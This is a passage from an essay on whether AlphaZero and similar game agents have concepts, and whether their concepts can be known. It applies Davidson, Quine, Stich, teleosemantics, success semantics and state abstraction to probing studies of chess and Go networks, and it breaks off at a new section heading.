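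Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. This could help separate the three accounts. A player could test how the plan changes when a particular pawn stands one square further back, and so find out which features of the position the choice depends on.

### Go after AlphaGo

Many more people have learned from self-taught programs in Go than took part in the chess study. *Computers and chess masters* summarises work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of Go players' decisions was fairly stable until a free engine based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Decision quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off in less than two years at a gain of about two percentage points. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

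Other things besides programs of this kind changed in Go after 2016, so the timing alone proves little. A study by Shin and colleagues, described in the same article, used Korean professionals serving in the army as a natural comparison group because they had no access to the new engine. These players did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The grandmaster study had no comparison group that went without the teaching.

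In 2023, Shin and colleagues linked the improvement to novelty, finding that less familiar decisions tended to be better once the engines had arrived. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports their finding that human games from 2018 to 2021 had markedly more new opening play, as well as better moves.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that replayed 300 years of human games and found that a program like AlphaGo Zero agreed with the human move increasingly often, with a steep rise from 2017. Players may have copied the engines' moves without learning their concepts. Copying works well in openings, where the same positions recur, and if an engine also grades the players' moves, the copied moves will automatically score higher. The grandmasters had to find moves in positions they had not seen, so the chess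 study is better evidence of learning something general, although it is much smaller.

Professional Go players' accounts suggest that they have learned a good deal from AI that they can't put into words. In Michelle Kim's article *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, one top player says that learning from AI is more about developing an intuition than reasoning through each move. Another contributor says that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind the engines' moves.

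Most players can't learn even that much from an engine's raw output. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that people, especially non-experts, often can't follow the lines engines recommend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) is more hopeful because newer game-playing models can explain their choices in English, though these explanations have to use words people already know.

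### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for machine concepts because we don't have enough words for them. Based on the grandmaster study, they describe AlphaZero's concepts as "alien, but learnable". Chess players share words such as "fork" and "pin", which developed as they played and discussed games together. Without these words, their conversations would be very long-winded. Hewitt and colleagues think people who want to understand AlphaZero will need to develop a similar vocabulary for what it does.

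Hewitt and colleagues tried the idea on language models by adding new words. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they trained only the lists for the new words, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One new word stood for a human concept of how long an answer should be, and another for how varied the answers should be. Using these words in prompts changed the model's responses accordingly. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good response, so that people could see what the model produced when prompted with it. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post on this line of work, argues that a new word lets people use the model's existing language abilities to explore the concept.

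AlphaZero has no language, so only people could use a word for the concept behind 21.Qd2. Researchers could use such a word to test whether players have learned the concept. They could give several players the same coined label with the same prototypes, then ask each player to sort new positions by whether the label applies. If the players agreed with one another and with the concept vector, that would be much better evidence that they had learned the vector's concept than a few moves that match AlphaZero's. If they agreed with one another but not with the vector, they would have a new human concept inspired by AlphaZero.

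One objection to coining new words is that people can often describe new knowledge with a longer combination of existing ones. Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept at length, but argue that a short word is still useful because people can combine it with others, as "house" is used in "houseboat" and "courthouse". This practical case for new words does not depend on machines having concepts that people could never express.

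### Whether a teachable concept is foreign

"On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), by the philosopher Donald Davidson, casts doubt on that stronger idea. Davidson argued against the claim that different people, cultures or periods might think in ways so different that they cannot be compared. He took having a conceptual scheme to go with having a language, so two speakers have different schemes only if neither can translate the other.

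A conceptual scheme is supposed to fit the world or our experience of it. Davidson argued that saying a set of sentences fits all the evidence just means that the sentences are true. A completely foreign scheme would therefore be a language that is largely true but impossible to translate. He held that we cannot make sense of this combination, because the clearest account of truth for a language, by the logician Alfred Tarski, explains when each sentence is true by translating it into a language we understand.

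Applied to chess, the argument suggests that teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters undermines the claim that those concepts are foreign. A concept that a grandmaster can learn from four positions cannot be beyond human thought, and the grandmaster can then discuss it with other players. The search also kept only concepts that another agent could learn, so it could not have found one that can't be taught.

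Davidson's argument leaves much of Schut and colleagues' claim intact. They claim only that people do not have these concepts yet, which is compatible with people learning them later. If the players did learn AlphaZero's concepts, they acquired concepts they had lacked before the lesson. The argument counts only against the further idea, suggested by the word "alien", that AlphaZero's way of representing chess is incommensurable with ours.

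Davidson's argument also doesn't transfer neatly to AlphaZero, because it concerns languages, whose sentences can be true or false, and AlphaZero's concept vectors are not sentences. His critics have also questioned whether translation into our language sets the limit on what others can think. Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, but they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to understand. We might stand in the same relation to some other mind. The five concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve could conceivably be examples, but the scores give no reason to think so.

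Davidson's treatment of partial failure, where most of a language translates and some of it does not, is closer to the grandmasters' situation. In his example, a friend sees a ketch sail past and admires the "handsome yawl". Both kinds of boat have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place. The friend may have misjudged where the mast stood, or may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. We decide by asking which interpretation makes better sense of everything else the friend says and does. Davidson thought that, beyond this, there is no general way to tell a difference in beliefs from a difference in concepts.

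In one position, AlphaZero pushes the pawn in front of its own king to b4. It may encode king safety much as players understand it but rate the danger here lower than they would. Or it may sort positions by a different property that agrees with king safety in most games but not in this one. A player who learns to find b4 could have learned either concept, and we can't ask AlphaZero questions to help tell them apart, as we could with a person.

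## The case that an agent's content is indeterminate

Some philosophers argue that a word or an internal state can fit two descriptions equally well, with no further fact to make one of them correct. They developed the argument for speakers of unknown languages and for animals, but it also applies to game agents. If they are right, there may be no fact about whether AlphaZero shares a player's notion of king safety or sorts positions by some other property, though most people would assume there is one, even if nobody ever finds it out.

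### One word, several translations

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagines a linguist visiting a community whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by saying "Gavagai?" on other occasions. People agree when a rabbit is present and disagree otherwise. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts attached to one another, and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. If the word meant either of these, people would agree and disagree on the same occasions. Pointing doesn't help, since nobody can point to a rabbit without pointing to some of its parts.

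The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The answer should be yes if the word means "rabbit" and no if it means "rabbit part". But the linguist also has to translate the expression for "is the same as", and could translate it as "belongs with". The ear belongs with the foot, so a "yes" would also fit "rabbit part". Quine argued that a translator can always make adjustments like this. Several complete translations would then fit everything the speakers are disposed to say but disagree with one another, and there would be no fact of the matter about which is right.

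Quine's conclusion depends on his view that only observable behaviour could make a translation correct. Researchers have much more evidence than behaviour for AlphaZero, because they can record every activation for any position. Even so, his example is harder to deal with than a confounder in a probing study. "Rook on an open file" and "rook with many moves" usually apply together, but a researcher can find positions where only one does, whereas a rabbit and its attached parts are never found separately.

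### A dog and its bone

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, describes a dog, Fido, who watches his master bury a meaty bone and then digs at that spot. The obvious explanation is that Fido believes a bone is there and wants it. Stich thinks such explanations work about as well for dogs as for people, but it is hard to say exactly what Fido believes. Fido knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would ignore the tiny bones of the middle ear, but he would accept a plastic bone covered in meat-flavoured soy protein, and nobody could explain the difference to him. We would not say that a person this ignorant had beliefs about bones.

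The philosopher David Armstrong had suggested that the dog has concepts of its own, whose exact content animal psychologists might discover after generations of work. Stich's reply bears directly on probing. Even if the psychologists found every shape, texture and molecule that sets off Fido's bone-recognising behaviour, he argues, they would still have no sentence that states Fido's belief. "Fido believes there is a bone in front of him" would still be wrong, for the reasons above. "Fido believes there is an object with these shapes and molecules in front of him" would be even worse, since only someone who knew geometry and organic chemistry could believe that.

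Researchers of AlphaZero would be in the same position even if they had a perfect rule for when a probe or an autoencoder feature is active. They could predict exactly when the state occurs, but "the king is unsafe" might still be the wrong way to express its content.

Stich's explanation is that we can comfortably attribute a specific belief only to someone who has many related beliefs that largely match our own. The greater the mismatch, the less sense the attribution makes. He notes that Davidson made a similar point but required the background beliefs to be mostly true, while Stich requires only that we share them.

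Beliefs normally interact with desires and perceptions to produce behaviour, and they also have a content that we can state. Stich then argues that "organisms or automata" could have states with the first feature and not the second. If we call these states beliefs, we have to accept beliefs that are neither true nor false, and it becomes hard to say what good reasoning from them would be. If we don't, then whether a creature has beliefs depends on how much it resembles us, and a future scientist with a radically different theory would have no beliefs. Stich thinks our ordinary concept of belief doesn't settle whether such states are beliefs.

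### Belief without language

In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson discusses a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, runs on to the oak and paws at its trunk. Malcolm concluded that the dog thought the cat had gone up the oak.

Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Davidson asks whether the dog thought that the cat had gone up the oldest tree in sight. A person who doesn't know the tree's age can believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree, but nothing the dog does shows that it believes one rather than the other. Davidson adds that a belief about a tree requires many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water. None of these beliefs in particular is essential, but without a good number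 of them there is no reason to say that the belief is about a tree.

Davidson also made the more ambitious argument that animals without language have no beliefs at all. To have a belief, he claimed, one must understand that beliefs can be false. Someone who thinks there is a coin in their pocket, and is surprised to find it empty, realizes that their belief was false. He thought that creatures get this idea of objective truth by communicating in language, but admitted that he couldn't show there was no other way to get it.

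AlphaZero has something a little like surprise, because its training algorithm compares the network's value output with the actual result of the game and then adjusts the parameters. But nothing in the published design makes the network itself represent that an earlier estimate was wrong.

Davidson's ambitious argument has many critics. *Davidson on Believers* argues that, on the argument's most plausible readings, experiments can refute at least one of its premises. Starzak and Newen list several alternatives to his view, including that beliefs can have content that involves no concepts and that animals can have concepts without language. The ambitious argument is also of limited use to a defender of indeterminacy, because if AlphaZero has no beliefs, it has no belief whose content could be indeterminate. Davidson's point about background beliefs is therefore more relevant.

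Chater and Heyes (1994), in *Animal Concepts*, extended this kind of doubt to the psychology of concepts. According to Aguilera (2011), they hold that it makes no sense to attribute concepts to animals without language. For example, a pigeon may learn to peck only at photographs of trees. If "the pigeon has the concept of a tree" means only that it sorts photographs this way, the claim repeats the result of the experiment. If it means that the pigeon has the concept people have, the experiment doesn't come close to showing it. The same problem applies to AlphaZero. Under McGrath and colleagues' broad definition of a concept, saying that AlphaZero represents king safety adds little to the probe's score.

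### The argument for game agents

These sources suggest the following argument about AlphaZero and king safety.

1. The probe result for king safety fits several different properties of positions.
2. AlphaZero has no language that could show which of these properties its internal state is about.
3. AlphaZero's other states do not match the network of beliefs that gives "king safety" its sense for a player.
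4. Only the evidence in the probe result, a language or a matching network of beliefs could make the state about one of these properties and not the others.

Therefore, no fact settles which of the properties the state is about.

Quine, Stich and Davidson inspired the first three premises, but the conclusion does not follow without the fourth.

The probing evidence strongly supports premise 1, because probing cannot distinguish a concept from a confounder. But the premise concerns one kind of result, and other experiments can reduce the number of properties that fit. In Leela Chess Zero, switching off the feature for a pawn on g2 had nearly the same effect on a checkmating move as removing the pawn, which rules out many other descriptions of that feature. McGrath and colleagues ran no comparable test for king safety.

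Premise 2 is true because of how AlphaZero works, regardless of what probing shows. It would be less clearly true of a language model that plays chess and explains its moves, though someone would still have to show that the phrase "king safety" in an explanation describes the internal state that produced the move.

The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. A player believes, for example, that an exposed king matters more while the queens are on the board, that castling usually helps, and that a safe king can be worth a pawn. AlphaZero's network has states that correspond roughly to many related concepts, since probes also recover material, mobility and threats. McGrath and colleagues found that king safety helps to predict the value output, as one would expect if the network treated it as a reason to prefer a position. Researchers could test whether the network also matches the player's other beliefs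 by checking whether the probe's score rises after castling, and whether it affects the value output less once the queens are off the board.

The match would probably be partial. AlphaZero's willingness to advance the pawn in front of its king suggests that some of the connections differ. Stich's principle comes in degrees, so a partial match would make "king safety" a partly suitable description, and the argument's conclusion would be less sharp. Probing also cannot show that any of these states are beliefs that the agent could reason with as a player does.

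Premise 4 is a claim about what gives a state its content, so no probe could support it. Someone might hold that a state's content also depends on what the state did during training or, as success semantics holds, on what must be true for the resulting moves to succeed. A defender of indeterminacy would need to show that these facts are irrelevant or that they too fit several properties.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

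People who say that an agent's content is indeterminate may mean that we can't know it, that we can't express it, or that there is no determinate content to know or express.

| Claim | What it would mean in chess | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| We cannot know the content | A state tracks either enemy pieces near the king or a coming mating attack, and the evidence doesn't show which | Tests on positions where only one of the two is present |
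| We cannot express the content in our words | A state tracks a definite set of pawn formations that no existing word or short phrase covers | A long description or a new word that people learn to apply correctly |
| There is no determinate content | Every fact about the network, its training and its use fits two properties equally well | A well-supported theory of content that selects one of them |

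Each claim can be true when the next one is false. We will never know how many pieces were left on the board in an unrecorded game, but it was a definite number and we have a word for it. A colour can be a definite shade and have no name. Something can therefore be unknown or unnamed and still be definite.

Premise 1 supports the claim that we don't currently know what AlphaZero's state is about. It doesn't show that we could never know, because nobody has run most of the relevant tests. Stich's argument about Fido concerns whether we can put a belief into words, since his psychologists know everything relevant and still can't complete the sentence "Fido believes that". Of these arguments, only Quine's is meant to support the third claim.

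The philosophers Newen and Starzak reject both Davidson's and Stich's arguments against animal beliefs. Their abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *What it means when animals have beliefs*, calls Davidson's argument ontological (about what exists) and Stich's epistemological (about what we can know). The second label is slightly misleading, because Stich says that the problem isn't a lack of information about animals, and that nothing we could discover would let us state what Fido believes.

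### Thoughts that do not fit into sentences

In *Why We Can't Say What Animals Think* (2013), Beck accepts that we struggle to state animals' thoughts, but his explanation still treats those thoughts as having content. He considers four possible causes: that we have not spent enough time on the problem, that animals can't speak, that the contents of their thoughts are unfamiliar to us, and that their thoughts have a different format from sentences. Danón explains in *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística* that Beck rejects unfamiliar contents as the cause and favours the difference in format.

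A photograph differs in format from a sentence. It can show a garden accurately or inaccurately, so it has a definite content, but no sentence conveys exactly what it shows. Pigeons seem to represent amounts in a similar way, using *analogue magnitude* states, which are greater when there is more of something, roughly as the level of liquid in a tube is higher when there is more liquid. If a pigeon sees about forty seeds, the sentence "there are forty seeds" is too exact, and "there are many seeds" leaves out most of what the pigeon registers.

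*Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content* discusses Beck's earlier argument that such states are not conceptual because they seem to fail the Generality Constraint. This constraint requires that anyone who can think that one thing is red and another is round can also think that the first is round. The paper replies that pigeons probably lack numerical concepts but may have "numerical-ish" ones that meet the constraint.

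AlphaZero's activations are also graded numbers, so a pattern of them could carry precise information about an exposed king that any English description would round off. This would explain why "king safety" never fits perfectly, even if the state has a definite content. But it would not show that the state has one, because Beck's account explains why a content is hard to state only if something has already given the state a content.

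*Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001) proposes describing the content of animals' thoughts without looking for a matching sentence, using theories that treat a content as a set of possible situations. In chess, one could describe a state's content as the set of positions in which the state would be correct, without needing a name for the set. This would also eliminate some of Quine's alternatives, because "a bishop is on d5" and "d5 is going through a bishop-holding stage" are true in the same positions and so would count as one content.

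The remaining problem is to choose the set of positions that the state represents. It can't be every position in which the state occurs, because then the state could never be wrong. If a pattern for mating attacks also occurs in a few harmless positions, something other than a list of positions has to make those occurrences errors rather than part of what the pattern represents.

### Several scales for one quantity

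Davidson argued that the indeterminacy of interpretation is harmless by comparing it to the measurement of temperature. A room can be at both 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit without its temperature being unsettled, because a fixed rule, $F = 1.8C + 32$, converts one number into the other. We use sentences to keep track of people's mental states much as we use numbers to keep track of temperatures, and more than one system of sentences may work.

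The Othello network provides an example where the comparison works well. As before, let $m$ record whose disc it is and $t$ whose turn it is, and let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one. Then

$$c = mt \quad \text{and} \quad m = ct .$$

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" and "yours" into "black" and "white" and back without losing information. Asking which pair the network represents may then be like asking whether a room is really 20 degrees Celsius or really 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

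One temperature scale can still be more useful than another. The volume of a gas at constant pressure is proportional to its temperature in kelvins but not in degrees Celsius, so the law is simpler in kelvins. Similarly, a linear probe can read "mine" and "yours" from the Othello network much more accurately than "black" and "white". This is a good reason to prefer describing the network in terms of "mine" and "yours", but it doesn't make the other description false.

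The comparison with measurement doesn't help when no rule converts one description into the other. For example, no formula turns "rook on an open file" into "rook with seven or more moves", because some positions have one property and not the other. The same goes for Stockfish's king-safety score and a simple count of enemy pieces near the king. The descriptions in each pair are competing hypotheses about what the network tracks, and if it tracks just one thing, at least one must be inaccurate. The measurement reply therefore shows that some of the indeterminacy is harmless, and experiments would have to settle the rest.

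### A limited indeterminacy

Some philosophers who think mental states get their content from biology accept that this content can be indeterminate. According to *teleosemantics*, roughly, what a state represents depends on the conditions under which states of that kind helped an organism's ancestors survive and reproduce. A frog shoots out its tongue when a small dark speck crosses its field of vision. This fed the frog's ancestors because the specks were usually insects. Teleosemanticists have argued for decades about whether the frog's internal state represents a speck or an insect, since both played a part in how such states helped its ancestors.

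Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, suggests that a theory of content may not need to choose a single content for each state. A theory is semantically indeterminate if some state meets the theory's conditions for having two or more contents, and Bergman calls the set of those contents the state's *indeterminacy profile*. He thinks such a theory may be correct, because the frog's state really could have several contents.

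The state still can't represent just anything. Neil Armstrong's walk on the moon played no part in feeding frogs, so it isn't in the profile. The contents in a profile also have to be compatible. "There is a speck" and "there is an insect" can both be true, and each captures part of what the state does. Bergman compares the result to a mosaic. The state is a better indicator of specks, because specks trigger it directly, but the presence of an insect makes better sense of the frog's behaviour.

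A made-up chess example shows how one could measure this. Suppose a pattern in a network's activations occurs in 1,000 positions and makes a defensive move more likely. In 950 of them, several enemy pieces are near the player's king. In 700 of those 950, the opponent can force checkmate unless the player defends, and defending helps only in these 700.

| Candidate content | How often it is true when the pattern occurs | How often defending helps when it is true |
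|---|---|---|
| Several enemy pieces are near the king | 95% | 74% |
| The opponent threatens to force checkmate | 70% | 100% |

The pattern indicates nearby enemy pieces more reliably than it indicates a threat of checkmate, but the threat better explains why defending is useful. On Bergman's approach, the profile could include both contents, and a description that gave only one would be incomplete. AlphaZero has no biological ancestors, so applying this approach to it assumes that training can play the role of natural selection. That is plausible up to a point, since training strengthens patterns that help predict results and search outcomes.

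Bergman's proposal has some drawbacks. His version of teleosemantics also allows the frog's state to represent an image on its own retina, which hardly anyone accepts, and he leaves open whether to exclude such contents. The proposal also makes correctness a matter of degree, because the state can be right about the speck and wrong about the insect. In earlier work, he supported the proposal by comparing it with vague words such as "tall", but he now thinks that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon. A profile has a sharp boundary between the contents that belong to it and those that don't, whereas "tall" has no sharp boundary.

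Martínez (2010), in *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology*, argues that teleosemantics can avoid this indeterminacy. Properties such as being small and dark and being nutritious occur together in flies for a reason, and Martínez proposes that the frog's state represents this natural cluster rather than any single property in it. The rules of chess likewise explain why some properties cluster, for example why a missing pawn shelter tends to go with checks along open lines, so an agent's state might represent the whole cluster. That cluster may not be what players call "king safety", and the clusters that matter in AlphaZero's own games may differ from those in human games.

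### Functional concept proxies

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, offers a way to describe what networks do without deciding what their states are about. He uses an undemanding account of concepts, on which they are fairly stable but revisable representations that explain what people and animals can do. A creature must be able to combine them and use them when the thing they represent isn't there. He argues there is little reason to think current networks have concepts even in this sense.

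Boge argues instead that neural networks develop *functional concept proxies*. A state is a functional concept proxy relative to a set of tasks $T$ if it plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in $T$, but fails to do so in at least one task outside $T$. The definition is deliberately broad, and Boge accepts that an automatic door may have a proxy for *person*. But the door's designers built that proxy in, whereas neural networks can develop proxies without anyone building them in.

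Boge's evidence includes a network that generates pictures of scenes. When researchers switched off the units that corresponded to trees, its pictures had fewer trees, so these units had a causal role like that of a concept. But other units produced meaningless greyish-violet smudges, and the researchers improved the pictures by switching those units off. Boge thinks a person with a concept of a bed would never learn to connect beds with such smudges. He concludes that the network had learned statistical patterns among pixels.

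A proxy may also stand in for a concept that nobody has yet. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its trainer, and researchers use its name for networks that succeed by relying on misleading features of their data. Boge calls the opposite case, in which a network succeeds because it has found a real and general pattern that people lack the concepts to understand, the *Actually Smart Hans Problem*. He describes a network that learned to predict a pendulum's motion and had three units in its narrowest layer. One tracked the damping, another tracked the spring constant, and the third was barely active. The researchers could recognise these quantities because they already knew which ones to compare the units with, which would be impossible for a quantity that physicists hadn't thought of.

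Boge does not discuss AlphaZero, but on his account a successful probe would not show that AlphaZero has a proxy for king safety, because a proxy has to play a causal role. Evidence of that role would have to come from interventions, such as amplifying a concept vector. A researcher would also have to specify the tasks for which a state serves as a proxy. A state might serve as a proxy for king safety in ordinary chess but not in Chess960 or in explaining why a king is unsafe.

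One state can be a proxy for more than one concept. In games where an exposed king nearly always has enemy pieces around it, the same state could be a proxy for both *unsafe king* and *enemy pieces nearby*. Adding positions where the nearby pieces are harmless would separate the two. Boge's definition turns part of the question about content into one researchers can investigate, namely which tasks a state can handle. It also avoids the conclusion of the numbered argument, since a state doesn't need a unique content to be a proxy. Boge goes further and doubts that the patterns networks learn have any content. Hutto (2013), in *Why Believe in Contentless Beliefs?*, defends a related view about people and animals, that the most basic kind of believing has no content.

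The machine-only concepts that Schut and colleagues looked for in AlphaZero would be good candidates for the Actually Smart Hans Problem. Boge thinks the problem is worse for systems with mere proxies, because they can't explain what they have found. The grandmaster study suggests a partial way around this, since researchers can select positions that illustrate a pattern even when the system can't describe it. But the study is weak evidence that the players learned the pattern itself.

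Boge's reason for denying that networks have concepts is also harder to apply to chess. In a picture of a bedroom, people can see that a violet smudge is a mistake. When AlphaZero's activations link an exposed king with a good position, a player may also think this is a mistake, but the player may be wrong and lose the game.

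## The case that useful distinctions fix an agent's concepts

Whether an agent wins doesn't depend on how closely its states resemble ours, so success might give a standard for what those states are about. Success semantics builds a theory of content on this idea. If it is right, the last premise of the indeterminacy argument is false, because the conditions for success of the actions a state causes are a further fact that can give the state one content and not another.

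### A chicken and a caterpillar

Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician, suggested the idea in "Facts and Propositions" (1927). He considered a chicken that refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. The chicken has no words, but Ramsey argued that its refusal counts as a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous because refusing them is "useful if, and only if, the caterpillars were actually poisonous". The belief is about poison rather than, say, the caterpillars' colour, because the usefulness of refusing them depends on whether they are poisonous.

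J. T. Whyte (1990) extended the proposal to every belief. *Success semantics* (Nanay 2012) quotes his definition, which says that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action caused by that belief and any given desire will fulfil the desire. Suppose someone wants cookies, has a certain belief, and therefore opens the cupboard. Opening it gets them cookies if the cookies are in the cupboard, so they believe that the cookies are in the cupboard.

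José Luis Bermúdez, in *Thinking Without Words* (2003), used success semantics to attribute thoughts to creatures that have no language. The theory suits them because it relies on what a creature does and how that turns out, not on what it would say. For example, Stich's dog Fido digs where his master buried a bone. Digging gets Fido what he wants if there is something meaty to chew at that spot, whether it is a bone or a plastic copy coated in soy protein. The content of his belief is then roughly that there is something meaty to chew here. That sentence only has to state the condition for success, and Fido need not understand it, so it would not matter if he lacked our concept of chewing too, as Stich could object.

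One difficulty is that an action usually depends on several beliefs at once. The philosopher Simon Blackburn points out that a person can be right about one fact and still fail because of another error. The standard reply, which Nanay compares to solving simultaneous equations, is that each belief contributes to many actions, in combination with different beliefs each time. The belief about the cookies helps to explain opening the cupboard, telling a friend where to look and not going to the shop. Its content is whatever must be true for all these actions to succeed when the other beliefs involved are true.

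Another difficulty is that true beliefs don't guarantee success. Someone can be right that the cookies are in the cupboard and still fail to get them because the cupboard is locked. Whyte replied that people also act on a belief that nothing stands in the way. Nanay argues that this reply fails however one defines the extra belief. If it is the belief people need in order to act, its truth doesn't guarantee success, because people often act when they think they have only a chance of succeeding. If it is whatever belief would guarantee success, the theory becomes true by definition.

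Ramsey made his proposal only for simple beliefs that people don't put into words. Nanay goes back to that restriction and applies the theory only to states that directly guide an action, such as those that represent an object's position and weight when someone reaches for it. If such a state is correct, the action is more likely to succeed. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that this revision and a similar one by Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel leave the theory's main problems unsolved.

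Chess makes one of these problems smaller. Nothing on a chessboard is hidden, so chess has no equivalent of a locked cupboard that the player can't see. A player can still lose after a good move because of a later mistake, but a long series of games or a deep search can estimate how much the move improved the expected result. AlphaZero's states, unlike most human beliefs, feed almost directly into a choice of move, so they are closer to the simple cases Ramsey had in mind.

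### Grouping positions by what they call for

Success semantics concerns beliefs, which can be true or false. The corresponding claim for concepts is that an agent has the distinctions that affect whether its actions succeed. A distinction must be useful, meaning that an agent that ignored it would do worse, and the agent must draw it. KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person, can lose large ring-shaped groups of stones because it treats them as safe. That judgment counts as an error because the moves based on it fail.

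Research on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, offers an exact way to state which distinctions are useful. A *state abstraction* is a rule that sorts situations into groups, so that a program can treat every situation in a group as the same. Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman classified such rules in 2006, and Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise the classification. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of a series of decisions.)

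Let $Q(s,m)$ be the expected result of playing move $m$ in position $s$ and continuing as well as possible. Three of the rules put positions $s$ and $s'$ in the same group under these conditions:

- *Same best move*: the move with the highest $Q$ is the same in $s$ and $s'$.
- *Same best move and value*: the best move is the same and has the same expected result.
- *Same move values*: $Q(s,m) = Q(s',m)$ for every move $m$.

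The other two rules are stricter. One requires the values to match under every possible way of continuing, and the other requires each move to have the same immediate consequences.

Suppose a player can choose between moves $a$ and $b$ in each of four positions, and human players apply a label to some of those positions.

| Position | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0.9 | 0.2 | Yes |
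| $s_2$ | 0.9 | 0.2 | No |
| $s_3$ | 0.6 | 0.2 | Yes |
| $s_4$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | No |

Grouping by best move gives $\{s_1, s_2, s_3\}$ and $\{s_4\}$, because $a$ is better in the first three positions. Grouping by all move values gives $\{s_1, s_2\}$, $\{s_3\}$ and $\{s_4\}$. Grouping by the best move and its value gives the same three groups here. However, it would put a fifth position with values 0.9 and 0.5 in the group with $s_1$ and $s_2$, while grouping by all move values would not.

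The human label matches neither grouping, because it applies to $s_1$ but not to $s_2$, and no grouping by moves or values separates these two. An agent that drew only the useful distinctions could not have this concept, no matter how much data a researcher collected.

A probe could still appear to find the human concept. Suppose the four positions are equally common and the activations record only which group a position belongs to. With the best-move grouping, a probe can answer "yes" for the large group and "no" for $s_4$, which is right for three of the four positions. With the move-value grouping, it can also get three right: $s_3$, $s_4$ and one of the other two. Guessing would be right for half of them. A researcher might report that the agent represents the human concept fairly well, although the agent never separates the two positions that differ only in the label.

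Real labels vary in how well they fit. Schut and colleagues tested their vectors for human concepts on held-out positions, measuring how often positions with more of a concept scored higher. In layer 19 of AlphaZero's network, they did so 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces are on the board, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for terms from Stockfish's formula. Stockfish's terms may not match the distinctions AlphaZero makes, though a graded formula is also harder to fit than the presence of a piece.

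In real games, perhaps no two positions have exactly the same values, in which case grouping by exact value merges nothing. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, study rules that also merge nearly alike situations, and show that an agent can still choose nearly as well as possible. However, the groups may no longer be unique. If three positions have best moves worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the rule merges positions within 0.1 of each other, the middle position could join either neighbour but not both, because the outer two differ by 0.2.

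### A queen sacrifice that needs a pawn on h6

One way to test whether a feature matters is to compare positions that differ in nothing else. In Walsh and colleagues' method, a feature is irrelevant to a grouping if situations that differ only in that feature always fall into the same group. (Their printed definition says "relevant" where the condition describes irrelevance.)

Schut and colleagues give a pair of chess positions that comes close to this ideal. The pair comes from the prototype in which AlphaZero moves its bishop to g5, provokes the pawn move h6 and retreats to e3. A grandmaster who saw the same puzzle moved the bishop straight to e3. Both routes lead to the same position with Black to move, except that the pawn is on h6 after AlphaZero's route.

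The queen sacrifice several moves later leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but lost if it is still on h7. A strong player therefore has to distinguish the two positions in some way.

The comparison doesn't show which concept AlphaZero uses to distinguish them. Schut and colleagues call the pawn on h6 the critical element, but they also say that it leaves Black's king vulnerable. The grandmaster, after seeing AlphaZero's line, described the pawn as a hook for White's advance from g4 to g5. "Pawn on h6", "weakened king" and "hook for a pawn advance" are all true of one position and false of the other. Other positions could separate them:

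| Position | Pawn on h6 | King weakened |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's line | Yes | Yes |
| The grandmaster's line | No | No |
| Pawn on h7, but another pawn near the king is missing | No | Yes |
| Pawn on h6, but the king has moved to the other side of the board | Yes | No |

If AlphaZero's estimate of the sacrifice rose in the third position but not in the fourth, that would favour "weakened king". The researchers would also have to check whether the sacrifice works in those positions. AlphaZero might value it highly where it fails, in which case its state would be wrong there, or its rule might match neither row exactly.

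Grouping positions by move values recovers neither *pawn on h6* nor *weakened king*. A pawn on h6 matters in some positions and hardly at all in others, so the positions that contain one are scattered over many groups. The useful distinction is between positions where this kind of sacrifice works and positions where it doesn't, and the pawn's effect depends on much else on the board. This limits the exact version of the claim, because state abstraction sorts whole positions, while these concepts describe parts or aspects of them.

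In a puzzle for another concept that Schut and colleagues taught, AlphaZero and a grandmaster grouped the same position differently. The grandmaster rejected the pawn move a4 because Black's rook could go to c5 and keep Black's extra pawn. AlphaZero's line allows the rook move, treats the rook as badly placed there, and goes on pushing its own pawn to a6 to weaken Black's pawns. The grandmaster grouped the position with others in which a side is a pawn down for nothing, while AlphaZero grouped it with positions in which the pawn is worth giving up. If AlphaZero is right, its grouping follows the values of the moves more closely, and the grandmaster missed a useful distinction.

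### Boards that allow the same moves

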